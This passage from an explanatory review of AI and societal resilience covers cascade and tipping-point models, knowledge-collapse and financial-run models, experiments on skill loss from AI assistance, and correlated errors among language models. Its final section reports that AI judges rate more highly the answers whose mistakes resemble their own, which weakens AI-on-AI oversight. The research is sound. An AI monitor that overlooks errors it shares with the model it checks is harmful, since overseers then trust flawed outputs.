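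The model's main assumption is that the repair rate stays low while the damage mounts. Jedlička's objection to Kasirzadeh applies here, since people may repair more when things get worse. The collapse line at 50 is also arbitrary. D would be hard to measure because there is no obvious unit for adding a forgotten skill to an overdue software update. Researchers could more easily apply the equation to one thing at a time, such as a hospital's backlog of postponed operations.

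### Networks that depend on each other

A shared cause strikes everything at once, but failures can also pass back and forth. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks that need each other, such as power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need electricity. Each station depends on one computer and each computer on one station. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main part of its own network. The cascade then runs as follows:

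1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them stop.
2. These losses break the power network into pieces. Stations outside the largest piece stop, and so do their computers.
3. The computer network, which has different connections, now breaks up as well. Computers outside its largest piece stop, and so do their stations.
4. The process repeats until nothing more fails or hardly anything is left.

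The threshold can be calculated exactly for randomly connected networks. If each station has k links on average, a power network on its own keeps a main connected part as long as more than 1/k of its stations survive the initial failure. The interdependent pair needs more than 2.4554/k to survive. With an average of four links per station, the single network can lose almost 75% of its stations before it loses its main connected part, while the pair collapses after an initial loss of about 39%.

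The pair also collapses more suddenly. As more stations fail, a single network's main part shrinks smoothly to nothing, but in the pair about 31% of the stations still work just above the threshold and almost none just below it. Hubs, the few stations with very many links, help a single network because random failures usually miss them. They don't help the pair in the same way, because a hub can depend on a poorly connected computer that is easily cut off.

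These results depend on the assumption that every node needs a partner. A follow-up paper, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), describes what happens when some nodes can work alone, like a server with an emergency generator. The collapse was abrupt when 80% of nodes depended on the other network, but gradual when only 10% did. The paper illustrates the theory with the 2003 blackout in Italy. However, its map of the cascade shows a simulation on Italy's networks, with each server assigned to the nearest power station, rather than a record of what actually failed.

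Real power grids also behave differently because, when a line fails, its electricity takes other routes and can overload a line hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, included this in simulations of Poland's grid joined to a communication network. They disabled 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many nodes were connected to the other network. In two of their three versions, more connections made the grid sturdier, because the control centre could see which lines were overloaded and adjust supply or demand before the failures spread. More connections did harm only in the third version, where power equipment shut down as soon as its communication link failed, an assumption Korkali and colleagues consider unrealistic.

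The two groups reach opposite conclusions because Buldyrev and colleagues' links spread only failure, while most of Korkali and colleagues' links also carry help. An AI system that links a city's hospitals could do either. It could spread a scheduling error to all of them, or it could redirect patients from an overwhelmed hospital to others. Neither group studied AI, so their models can't show which effect would be larger.

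### Tipping points and their warning signs

The deficit model assumed a collapse line. Feedback within a system can instead create a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which a small further change moves the system to a different state that is hard to leave. Shallow lakes are the standard example. Water plants keep a lake clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. If enough fertiliser washes in, the water turns murky and the plants die. Without plants, the mud is loose and keeps the water murky, so reducing the fertiliser to its earlier level may not bring the plants back.

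*Anticipating Critical Transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) reviews what makes a network likely to tip all at once. If its units differ and have few connections, they tend to change one at a time, so the network changes gradually. Similar, highly connected units resist change together until they all shift at once. By analogy, this is a reason to worry about monoculture in AI, although the underlying studies mostly concern ecosystems.

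Close connections also help units recover from small, local damage, which can hide the danger of a wider collapse. Caribbean coral reefs recovered from one storm after another and seemed highly resilient. Then, in the 1980s, a disease killed the sea urchins that grazed on algae, and the reefs collapsed over a large area. Vredenburgh describes the same pattern in banks before 2008.

Slower recovery may still warn of a tipping point, because many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach one. Researchers call this *critical slowing down*. They can measure recovery directly or look for signs of slowing in ordinary fluctuations, which become larger and more strongly correlated from one measurement to the next. The deficit model shows the same signs when repair is slower. If the yearly harm varied at random, the correlation between one year's deficit and the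 next would be 0.8 at the higher repair rate and 0.95 at the lower one.

But the deficit equation has no tipping point, so it would be a mistake to take this slowing down as a sign of one. Scheffer and colleagues also warn that slowing down can have other causes, and that a sudden large shock can bring down a system that showed no slowing down beforehand. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, add that even when slowing down occurs, it is hard to detect statistically. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that, in a test on honey bees, the signal gave beekeepers no useful notice of a colony's collapse.

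Warning signals are even harder to use for societies. A beekeeper can measure the temperature of a hive, but a country has no equivalent single measurement. Estimating whether fluctuations have become more persistent takes a long run of comparable data, and AI tools can change a great deal before anyone has collected it. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of the theory, describes models of people and their environment in which human responses to trouble weaken the warning signals or keep the system permanently close to a tipping point. In these models, a signal can precede either a collapse or a successful rescue. It is also unclear whether a whole society has alternative stable states, as a lake does.

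### How accurate advice could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) derives a tipping point from people's incentives to learn. The model has two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge* is what a community shares, such as how diseases work and which treatments exist, and it goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. *Context-specific knowledge* concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Good decisions require both, and context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge to interpret it.

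A doctor who works hard on a difficult case learns about the patient. As a by-product, she adds a little to what the whole profession knows, perhaps by telling colleagues what she found. Knowing her patient better helps her, but her contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her own work. She therefore ignores the value of that contribution to everyone else when she decides how hard to work.

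AI enters the model as a source of accurate advice about the particular case. The better the advice, the less the doctor gains from studying the case herself. General knowledge has the opposite effect, because the more she understands about disease, the more she can do with the details of a case. She chooses the level of effort e at which a little more would cost as much as it gained her:

Δ × G(X) × λ × g(v + λe + τ) = e^(α−1)

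The left side is the benefit of a little more effort. X is the stock of general knowledge, and G(X) is the chance that it is accurate enough for the task. Δ is the extra value of getting both the general picture and the case right. The sum in brackets measures how precisely the doctor knows the case, based on her initial knowledge (v), her own effort (λe) and the AI's advice (τ). The function g gives the benefit of a little more precision, and this benefit shrinks as precision grows. The right side is the burden of a little more effort, and α determines how steeply that burden rises. More accurate AI raises τ, which lowers g and therefore effort.

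General knowledge then changes from one period to the next:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + mIe) + d

Here, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, m is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool, and d is how quickly knowledge goes out of date. As in the deficit model, there is an inflow and a loss, but now the inflow depends on the stock of knowledge, because people who inherit less general knowledge have less reason to make an effort.

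In the model, this feedback creates a trap when the *elasticity of effort*, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%, is above 4. This elasticity equals 1/(α−1). When general knowledge has almost gone, the effort needed to maintain the stock, X, is proportional to X², while the effort people actually make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 6, halving the stock cuts the necessary effort to a quarter but the actual effort to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls only by half, which is more than enough to maintain the stock, so it grows back.

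When the elasticity is above 4 and AI is not too accurate, the model has a high-knowledge equilibrium, a *knowledge-collapse* equilibrium with no general knowledge, and an unstable threshold between them. A community that starts above the threshold moves to the high equilibrium, and one that starts below it declines to zero general knowledge. More accurate AI lowers the high equilibrium and raises the threshold, which makes a community less resilient because a smaller loss of knowledge is enough to start the decline. At a critical level of accuracy, the high equilibrium and the threshold meet and disappear, and every community collapses.

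When the elasticity is below 4, there is no trap, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, which falls toward zero as the AI's advice approaches perfect accuracy.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that moderately accurate AI leaves people better off in the long run, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. They propose a permanent limit on the accuracy of AI advice, preceded if necessary by a temporary ban that lets general knowledge recover. The Stone Center's summary for general readers, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), presents both measures as necessary, but in the paper the ban is needed only if too little knowledge remains.

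The permanent limit on accuracy would be hard to set. For very large communities, the best accuracy is 1/α of the threshold at which collapse becomes unavoidable. Since α is below 1.25 whenever the trap exists, the best accuracy is more than 80% of that threshold. A regulator would have to set the limit without measured parameter values, because the analysis is, in Acemoglu and colleagues' words, "purely theoretical".

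### Objections to the knowledge-collapse model

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (July 2026) accept that the model identifies a real problem but make five objections to it. The most important is that its results depend on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured for this purpose and which probably varies a great deal. Doctors and lawyers have to keep learning because of licences, liability and reputation, while people whose work nobody checks may stop as soon as a machine gives them an answer. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about compulsory medical training, so the disagreement is mostly about how much one can learn about a whole economy from a model with a single elasticity.

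Measuring the elasticity would be difficult. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times, and recording how much their members contribute to public forums, documentation and shared repositories. They admit that this would measure a short-run change in contributions, not the elasticity in the model. They also define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues define it as the response to the reward for effort, so a value above 4 on Kallel and El Louadi's definition would not show that the trap exists.

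They also object that AI can produce general knowledge, citing AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. This is a fair criticism of the basic model, which assumes that it does not, but Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in two extensions. In the first, AI helps people pool what they know, and the main results still hold if this effect is not too strong. In the second, AI discovers things itself, as it can where a computer can check the answer. People still make less effort as AI advice improves, but general knowledge falls to a low level at worst, not to zero. That level depends on how much AI discovers, which probably differs greatly between fields such as mathematics and social work.

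The other three objections carry less weight. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the model treats the types of knowledge as fixed, although AI may create new skills that compensate for the lost ones. This is possible, but they do not show that it happens. They also point out that Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful proved exaggerated, as did later alarms about new technologies, but they concede that earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted thoughts, while AI can do some of the reasoning. Finally, they doubt that any company would deliberately make its product less accurate. This seems right, but it is an objection to the remedy, not to the diagnosis.

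One of their proposed tests would probably not settle the matter. They expect AI advice to get worse in fields where general knowledge has collapsed, and say that if it does not, the model's most distinctive prediction is refuted. But the AI's accuracy is fixed in the original equations, so the advice stays accurate and becomes useless because people no longer know enough to apply it. A better test would be whether people who have long relied on accurate advice make worse use of it than those who have not.

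Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises a different simplification. Each generation in the model consists of identical people who make one decision about effort, and the generations do not overlap. Robbins argues that overlapping generations would change the results about stability. Older people who learned before AI could keep teaching and answering questions, which might at least delay a collapse. The protection would last only if they passed on their knowledge before retiring, which would depend on whether younger people still had a reason to learn from them.

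### Skills that are hard to rebuild

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, finds a similar tipping point in a different way. He models *adaptive capacity*, which here means the ability to find a new way of working when conditions change. People maintain this ability by exploring, for example by diagnosing a problem themselves or trying an approach that may fail. It decays when work becomes routine. If AI supplies the answer straight away, people explore less.

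The tipping point comes from the assumption that capacity is harder to rebuild when little is left. For example, a hospital department that has lost the experienced mentors who could train newcomers quickly has to start almost from nothing. If rebuilding were relatively easy at low levels, capacity would recover smoothly. Battu gives reasons for his assumption but no measurements, and he chose his parameters for illustration. With those parameters and no AI use, capacity settles at about 95% of its maximum. It falls to 50% as AI use rises to 58% of the highest possible level, and declines towards zero if AI use rises further.

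Removing the AI may then fail to restore the capacity people have lost, so Battu recommends apprenticeships and protected practice, which rebuild it directly. However, the trap looks rather small in his own equations. With the same parameters, removing AI completely would let capacity recover as long as more than about 5% of it remained. A partial reduction in AI use would help less.

Battu's model comes closer than Acemoglu and colleagues' to describing a society facing a shock. Low capacity hardly affects familiar tasks, so productivity can rise while the ability to adapt declines, and the loss appears only when conditions change. The result reverses if AI encourages exploration, for example by suggesting several explanations and asking the user to test them. The effect therefore depends more on whether AI leaves people something to work out than on how much they use it.

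### Runs on the financial system

A financial panic can happen without any loss of skill. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models traders who each decide whether to "run", by selling or withdrawing their money, or stay. The financial system has a strength between 0 and 1, and a crisis occurs if the share of traders who run reaches that number. Traders who run receive nothing. Staying costs c, and those who stay receive b if there is no crisis. Traders have imperfect information about the system's strength and must guess what the others will do.

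In equilibrium, a crisis occurs whenever the system's strength is below c/b. If the cost of staying is half the possible payoff, every system with strength below 0.5 fails. A system of strength 0.4 would have survived if fewer than 40% of traders had run, but each trader runs because the others probably will.

If AI gives traders more precise information, the threshold stays where it is, but traders act more alike on either side of it. Ordinary days are calmer because fewer traders run from a sound system, but more of them run when the system is failing. If their AI systems also rely on the same data and similar models, each trader can expect the others to react the same way. The same facts can then lead either to calm or to a run, depending on what traders expect of one another.

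AI can also raise the threshold itself, because it trades faster. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that a human who tries to run succeeds with probability p, while an AI system always succeeds. If a share μ of traders are AI systems, a crisis occurs whenever the strength is below

(c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

With the invented values c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 when all traders are human, 0.4 when half are AI traders and 0.5 when all are. A system of strength 0.35 would survive in the all-human market but fail in the mixed one. The only difference is that more of the traders who try to leave succeed.

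In this formula, any technology that made it easier to get out during a panic would have the same effect as AI. The model shows that crises become more likely, but not how long they last, because it contains no measure of time. Danielsson and Uthemann do expect crises to unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks, but they base this on how quickly AI can trade and on events such as the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices.

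They suggest that central banks could lend automatically once prices fall by a set amount. If traders knew this in advance, they would have less reason to run, and the lending would start quickly enough to help.

The threshold rises only if AI traders escape more reliably than humans. They may not when everyone tries to sell at once, because even the fastest seller needs a buyer. Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate p, the costs of staying or the share of traders that are AI systems. Trading records from past panics might show how often automated and human traders managed to sell, and at what price.

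## Experiments on people who come to rely on AI

The models of lost knowledge assume that people learn or practise less when AI gives them the answers. Researchers can test this by giving some people an AI assistant, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had one. If researchers assign the assistant at random, the groups should be similar at the start, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from the AI. But most of the AI use in these experiments lasted an hour or less, while the worry about resilience is about years of use.

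### Maths practice with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students solved practice problems and then took a closed-book exam on similar problems. The school had already placed students in classrooms at random, and the researchers gave each classroom one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had either "GPT Base", a chat program much like ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with correct solutions and common student mistakes.

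Students without AI scored 28% on the practice problems, compared with about 42% for those with GPT Base and 64% for those with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the students without AI scored 32%, and the GPT Base students scored about 27%. Bastani and colleagues report this gap of five percentage points as a 17% reduction. The gap equals 0.19 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores vary, and would put the average GPT Base student at roughly the 42nd percentile of the group without AI. The GPT Tutor students did about as well on the exam as those without AI, despite scoring much higher on the practice problems.

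When asked directly for an answer, GPT Base was correct only 51% of the time, so students might have learned its mistakes. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tests this by matching each exam problem with a similar practice problem. If they had, students with GPT Base should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions it usually got wrong. The paper finds no clear sign of this for logical errors, the most common kind, and only a weak sign for arithmetic errors. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch". If so, a more accurate chatbot would not remove the harm. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both accuracy and willingness to give answers, so the experiment can't show whether hints alone would have prevented the harm.

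Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Students who don't notice they are learning less have little reason to change how they study.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

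The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

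Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four programmers had it write all their code, and they finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Four others began with a question or two but ended up delegating everything, and they scored 35%. Another four kept asking the AI to check or fix their code. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%.

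People who used the other patterns scored much higher. The two who had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. The three who asked for code and explanations together averaged 68%, and the seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65% in 22 minutes. Together these twelve averaged about 69%, close to the score of the programmers without AI. However, the groups were tiny and people chose how to work. A curious programmer might ask more questions and also learn more with any tool.

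In its summary of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), Anthropic expects larger effects from coding agents, which do more of the work themselves. That is plausible, since writing a question makes people think about the task, but the experiment used only a chat assistant.

### Giving up sooner

Losing the assistant may also make people less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised online experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and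 skipped 11%.

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the assistant could help weak participants meet that threshold. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. For the second experiment, they excluded people based on a short test taken without AI. Among the remaining 585, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the other group 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, 10% compared with 7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

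The third experiment tested 168 participants on reading passages. The AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the other group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. The evidence that AI made people give up is therefore stronger for reading questions than for fractions. The assistant in the fraction experiments had the correct solutions, which supports Bastani and colleagues' view that even accurate help can reduce learning.

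Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. Those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people who said they had not used the assistant at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Since both had worked without AI, the difference probably comes from differences between the people, even though all the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start. Such differences may also explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

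The stakes were also low, because participants' pay did not depend on correct answers and they knew there was no penalty for mistakes. Someone who skips a fraction problem on a website might try much harder when treating a patient.

### Experiments in which AI improved learning

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that ordinary chatbots helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it, and randomly chose which students were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher than the others. About a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they also wrote somewhat clearer and more relevant essays without help.

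Cheating explains part of the immediate gain, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that it accounts for at most about a third. Proctors' observations and students' own reports showed that the share of students who broke the rules on the first test was 12.6 percentage points higher in the AI group.

Time may explain the contrast with the programmers. Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes's students spent about 33 minutes on the task whether or not they had AI, and those who had it wrote less and read more. AI seems to help when people put the effort it saves into learning. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge that outside a laboratory, many students use it to finish sooner.

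An experiment in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. People who used AI heavily produced good work regardless of effort, but the only people who did substantially better on a later exercise without AI were those who had combined heavy use with sustained effort.

Some results fall in between. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI helped people play a board game but made no reliable difference when they later played alone. The participants who most often explained their reasoning to the AI did better alone than people who had never had its help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes feedback that showed people how their AI use was affecting their own practice. People who received this feedback asked the AI for fewer answers, but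 in the end did no better than people who had worked without AI.

Contractor and Reyes also combined 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. That average covers products ranging from plain chatbots to purpose-built tutors, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a company simply gives its staff a chatbot. Losses often came from experiments in which AI could do the practice for the learner, while gains often came from those in which it acted as a coach.

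### How long the effects last

Most of the losses come from tests taken within minutes. A few experiments waited longer, and they disagree.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Delay before the test | Result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | About 1,000 students in all groups, maths | Same session | 0.19 SD lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Same experiment | Same session | About the same |
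| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, new library | Minutes | 0.74 SD lower |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults, fractions | None | 0.20 SD lower |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 adults, reading | None | 0.42 SD lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates, new topic | Minutes, then one week | 0.27 SD higher both times |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Adults, cover letters | One day | 0.41 SD higher |
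| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates, course material | 45 days | 11 percentage points lower |

The cover-letter experiment by Lira, Goldstein, Ungar and Duckworth (2025) randomly assigned people to practise writing with or without AI. The AI group made less effort but improved more on a test the next day. They may have learned something simply from seeing a good letter. Contractor and Reyes mention another positive result, from programmers tested after one week, and say that their own finding agrees with the only other studies of retention. They overlook Barcaui's experiment, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) includes in a review of the evidence. In that experiment, students who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days than those who had studied in the usual way.

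The delay alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because AI designed for training can have lasting benefits. *AI-driven intelligent training enhances clinical competence in oncology residency* describes a randomised trial in which young cancer doctors who trained with an AI system scored 91% on retained skills three months later, compared with 77% for the others. Such a system gives trainees extra practice, whereas an office chatbot often does its users' work for them.

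### Three reasons people may be unable to take over

Someone may be unable to take over from an AI system because they never learned the skill, have lost it, or stopped paying attention while the AI was working. These problems need different remedies. A pilot who has forgotten a procedure needs practice, while one who knows it but has stopped watching the instruments may need the job to be redesigned.

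Experiments on beginners provide the best evidence about **skills people never learn**. None of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had used Trio before, so the AI group had no knowledge of it to lose. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that ultrasound trainees who learn to measure and interpret images only with AI may never become good enough to notice when the AI is wrong. The review found no direct evidence that this has happened in ultrasound.

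**Skill decay** is the loss of an ability someone already had, from using it rarely or never. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that practising well beyond first mastery protects against it. An experiment on decay would randomly assign competent people to work with or without AI for months, and test them without it before and after. None of the experiments in the table did this. The adults in Liu and colleagues' study already knew some fractions, but 15 minutes is too short a time to forget them. The AI group had probably missed the practice that prepared the others for the final problems.

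Research on fake news comes closer because it followed the same people for weeks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports that people judged news better with AI help but became worse at spotting false items alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the study had no group that went without AI over the same weeks, so something else, such as boredom, could have caused the decline. It also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss or gain in skill. The best-known evidence that experienced professionals lose skill is an observational study of colonoscopy, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls contested.

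*Brainrot* (2026) cites a brain-recording study by Kosmyna and colleagues, which found weaker connectivity between brain regions when people had more outside help with an essay. Liu and colleagues describe that study as limited by its small sample. Even in a large sample, weaker connectivity during assisted writing would mainly suggest that people were doing less of the work at the time. Researchers would have to test them later without help to show that they had lost an ability.

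**Lapses of attention** can affect people who still have the skill. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research showing that people watching for a rare signal are more likely to miss it as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer, and that operators check a machine less when it rarely fails. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who work with AI agents, some participants described approving actions while checking only whether the result seemed to work. One said of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

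An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, helps to separate the role of attention from that of skill. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experts' smaller drop suggests that skill helps but that people also need to use it, since the experts' accuracy should barely have fallen if missing skill were the whole explanation.

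Part of the drop reflects the loss of correct advice, and the radiologists had no unaided score for comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice pushed 223 health professionals below their unaided accuracy in a simulated diagnosis study. Neither result shows what happens after a year with a tool that is nearly always right. Dratsch and colleagues' system was wrong in 30% of the later cases. Research on rare signals suggests that people would be worse at catching an error that appeared once in a thousand cases.

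Supervision can also work well. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. Doctors who worked with the system caught most of these and made fewer errors overall. But they were testing a new tool in a trial, and might check less carefully once it became routine.

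### From individuals to a society

These losses make a society less resilient only if they last until a shock arrives, the shock requires the lost skill, and too few people still have it. The experiments with delayed tests measure only whether the losses last, over periods of a day to three months, and their results conflict.

Whether AI use causes a shortage of a skill depends on how many people had the skill to begin with, as well as on the average loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital needs four people who can calculate drug doses by hand during an outage. The hospital will cope if AI use reduces the number who can do so from 16 to 10, but not if it reduces the number from five to three, even though fewer people lose the skill in the second case. None of these experiments counted how many people in an organisation or profession could still do the work. Fan explains that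 this is hard to work out from existing data, because records of millions of AI conversations don't show what people can do without AI, and experiments that measure unaided ability have at most about a thousand participants. Fan concludes that the evidence supports no claim in either direction about a whole population.

Employers might also miss a shortage, because good work with AI is a poor guide to ability without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that AI users' assisted scores overpredicted their later unaided performance. In the board-game experiment, people who played better with AI tended to play slightly worse alone. A manager who chose an emergency team based on everyday results might therefore choose the wrong people.

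Liu and colleagues came closest to testing an emergency, because they removed the AI without warning. But real emergencies often involve harder problems than people have practised. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point in "Ironies of automation" (1983), which *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises. She argued that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to deal with the unexpected, while giving them less chance to maintain the skills they need for it.

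How quickly people recover a skill also matters. A nurse who is slow for an hour without AI is much less of a problem than one who needs a month of retraining. In the Irish ransomware attack, staff learned to keep paper records while the computers were still down. Liu and colleagues tested people on only three problems after taking the AI away, which is too few to show whether they would have caught up by the tenth problem.

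## Tests of whether AI systems make the same mistakes

If staff can no longer take over from an AI system, an organisation might use a second AI system to check the first. Hospitals and banks could also protect the public by choosing different systems from one another, so that the same error does not occur at all of them. Both protections work only if the systems make different mistakes. Researchers can test this on a large scale because hundreds of AI models have already answered the same questions.

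### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers look at their errors instead. Suppose two models answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and each gets 80 right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 questions. On those four, they would choose the same wrong answer about a third of the time, since each question has three wrong options.

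Now suppose both models are wrong on 12 questions and give the same wrong answer on nine of them. Their agreement when both are wrong is 9/12 = 75%, compared with 33% by chance. But this figure ignores the fact that they were wrong together 12 times instead of four. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that includes both facts, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

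CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two models give the same answer to 81 questions, and that answer is right on 72 and wrong on nine. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 65%, of questions. CAPA is therefore (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.45. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

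When two AI systems give the same wrong answer, their agreement makes it look right, whereas someone may notice and investigate if their wrong answers differ.

### More accurate models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from two public leaderboards. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected by chance. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

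Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or were more accurate. On HELM, agreement was about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and more than 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, agreement was about seven points higher for models from the same company, about eight for models with the same basic architecture, and about five for more accurate models. A hospital that buys its main system and its backup from different companies may therefore get less protection than it expects, especially if it buys the most accurate model from each.

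Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both sets of questions.

The researchers also had nine models judge written answers from 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct but only 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). A company that uses one AI model to check another may therefore miss errors that both make.

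### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Models can make errors on the same questions simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models always answer 60 of the 100 questions correctly and each independently has an even chance on each of the other 40. Each model still gets 80 right on average, but both are wrong on about 40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 questions instead of four. CAPA is about 0.23, although the models have no flaw in common.

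In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards, accounting for question difficulty. The excess correlation shrank a lot, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This result is not conclusive, because Jo and colleagues had to infer how hard each question was from the models' own answers. If all the models have the same blind spot, the method treats those questions as hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the models looked independent. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that the HELM models could be independent, or so alike that the method can't detect their similarity. The Hugging Face data give clearer evidence. Models from the same developers and families formed clusters that differences between subjects could not explain,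 so at least some of the shared error seems real.

A hospital that wants a backup may not care much about the cause, because a second system that fails on the same cases offers little protection. The cause does affect the remedy, since changing supplier might remove a shared flaw but won't make a hard case easier. It also matters when judging whether AI has made things worse, because human experts may fail on the same hard cases. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. The leaderboard studies made no such comparison with people.

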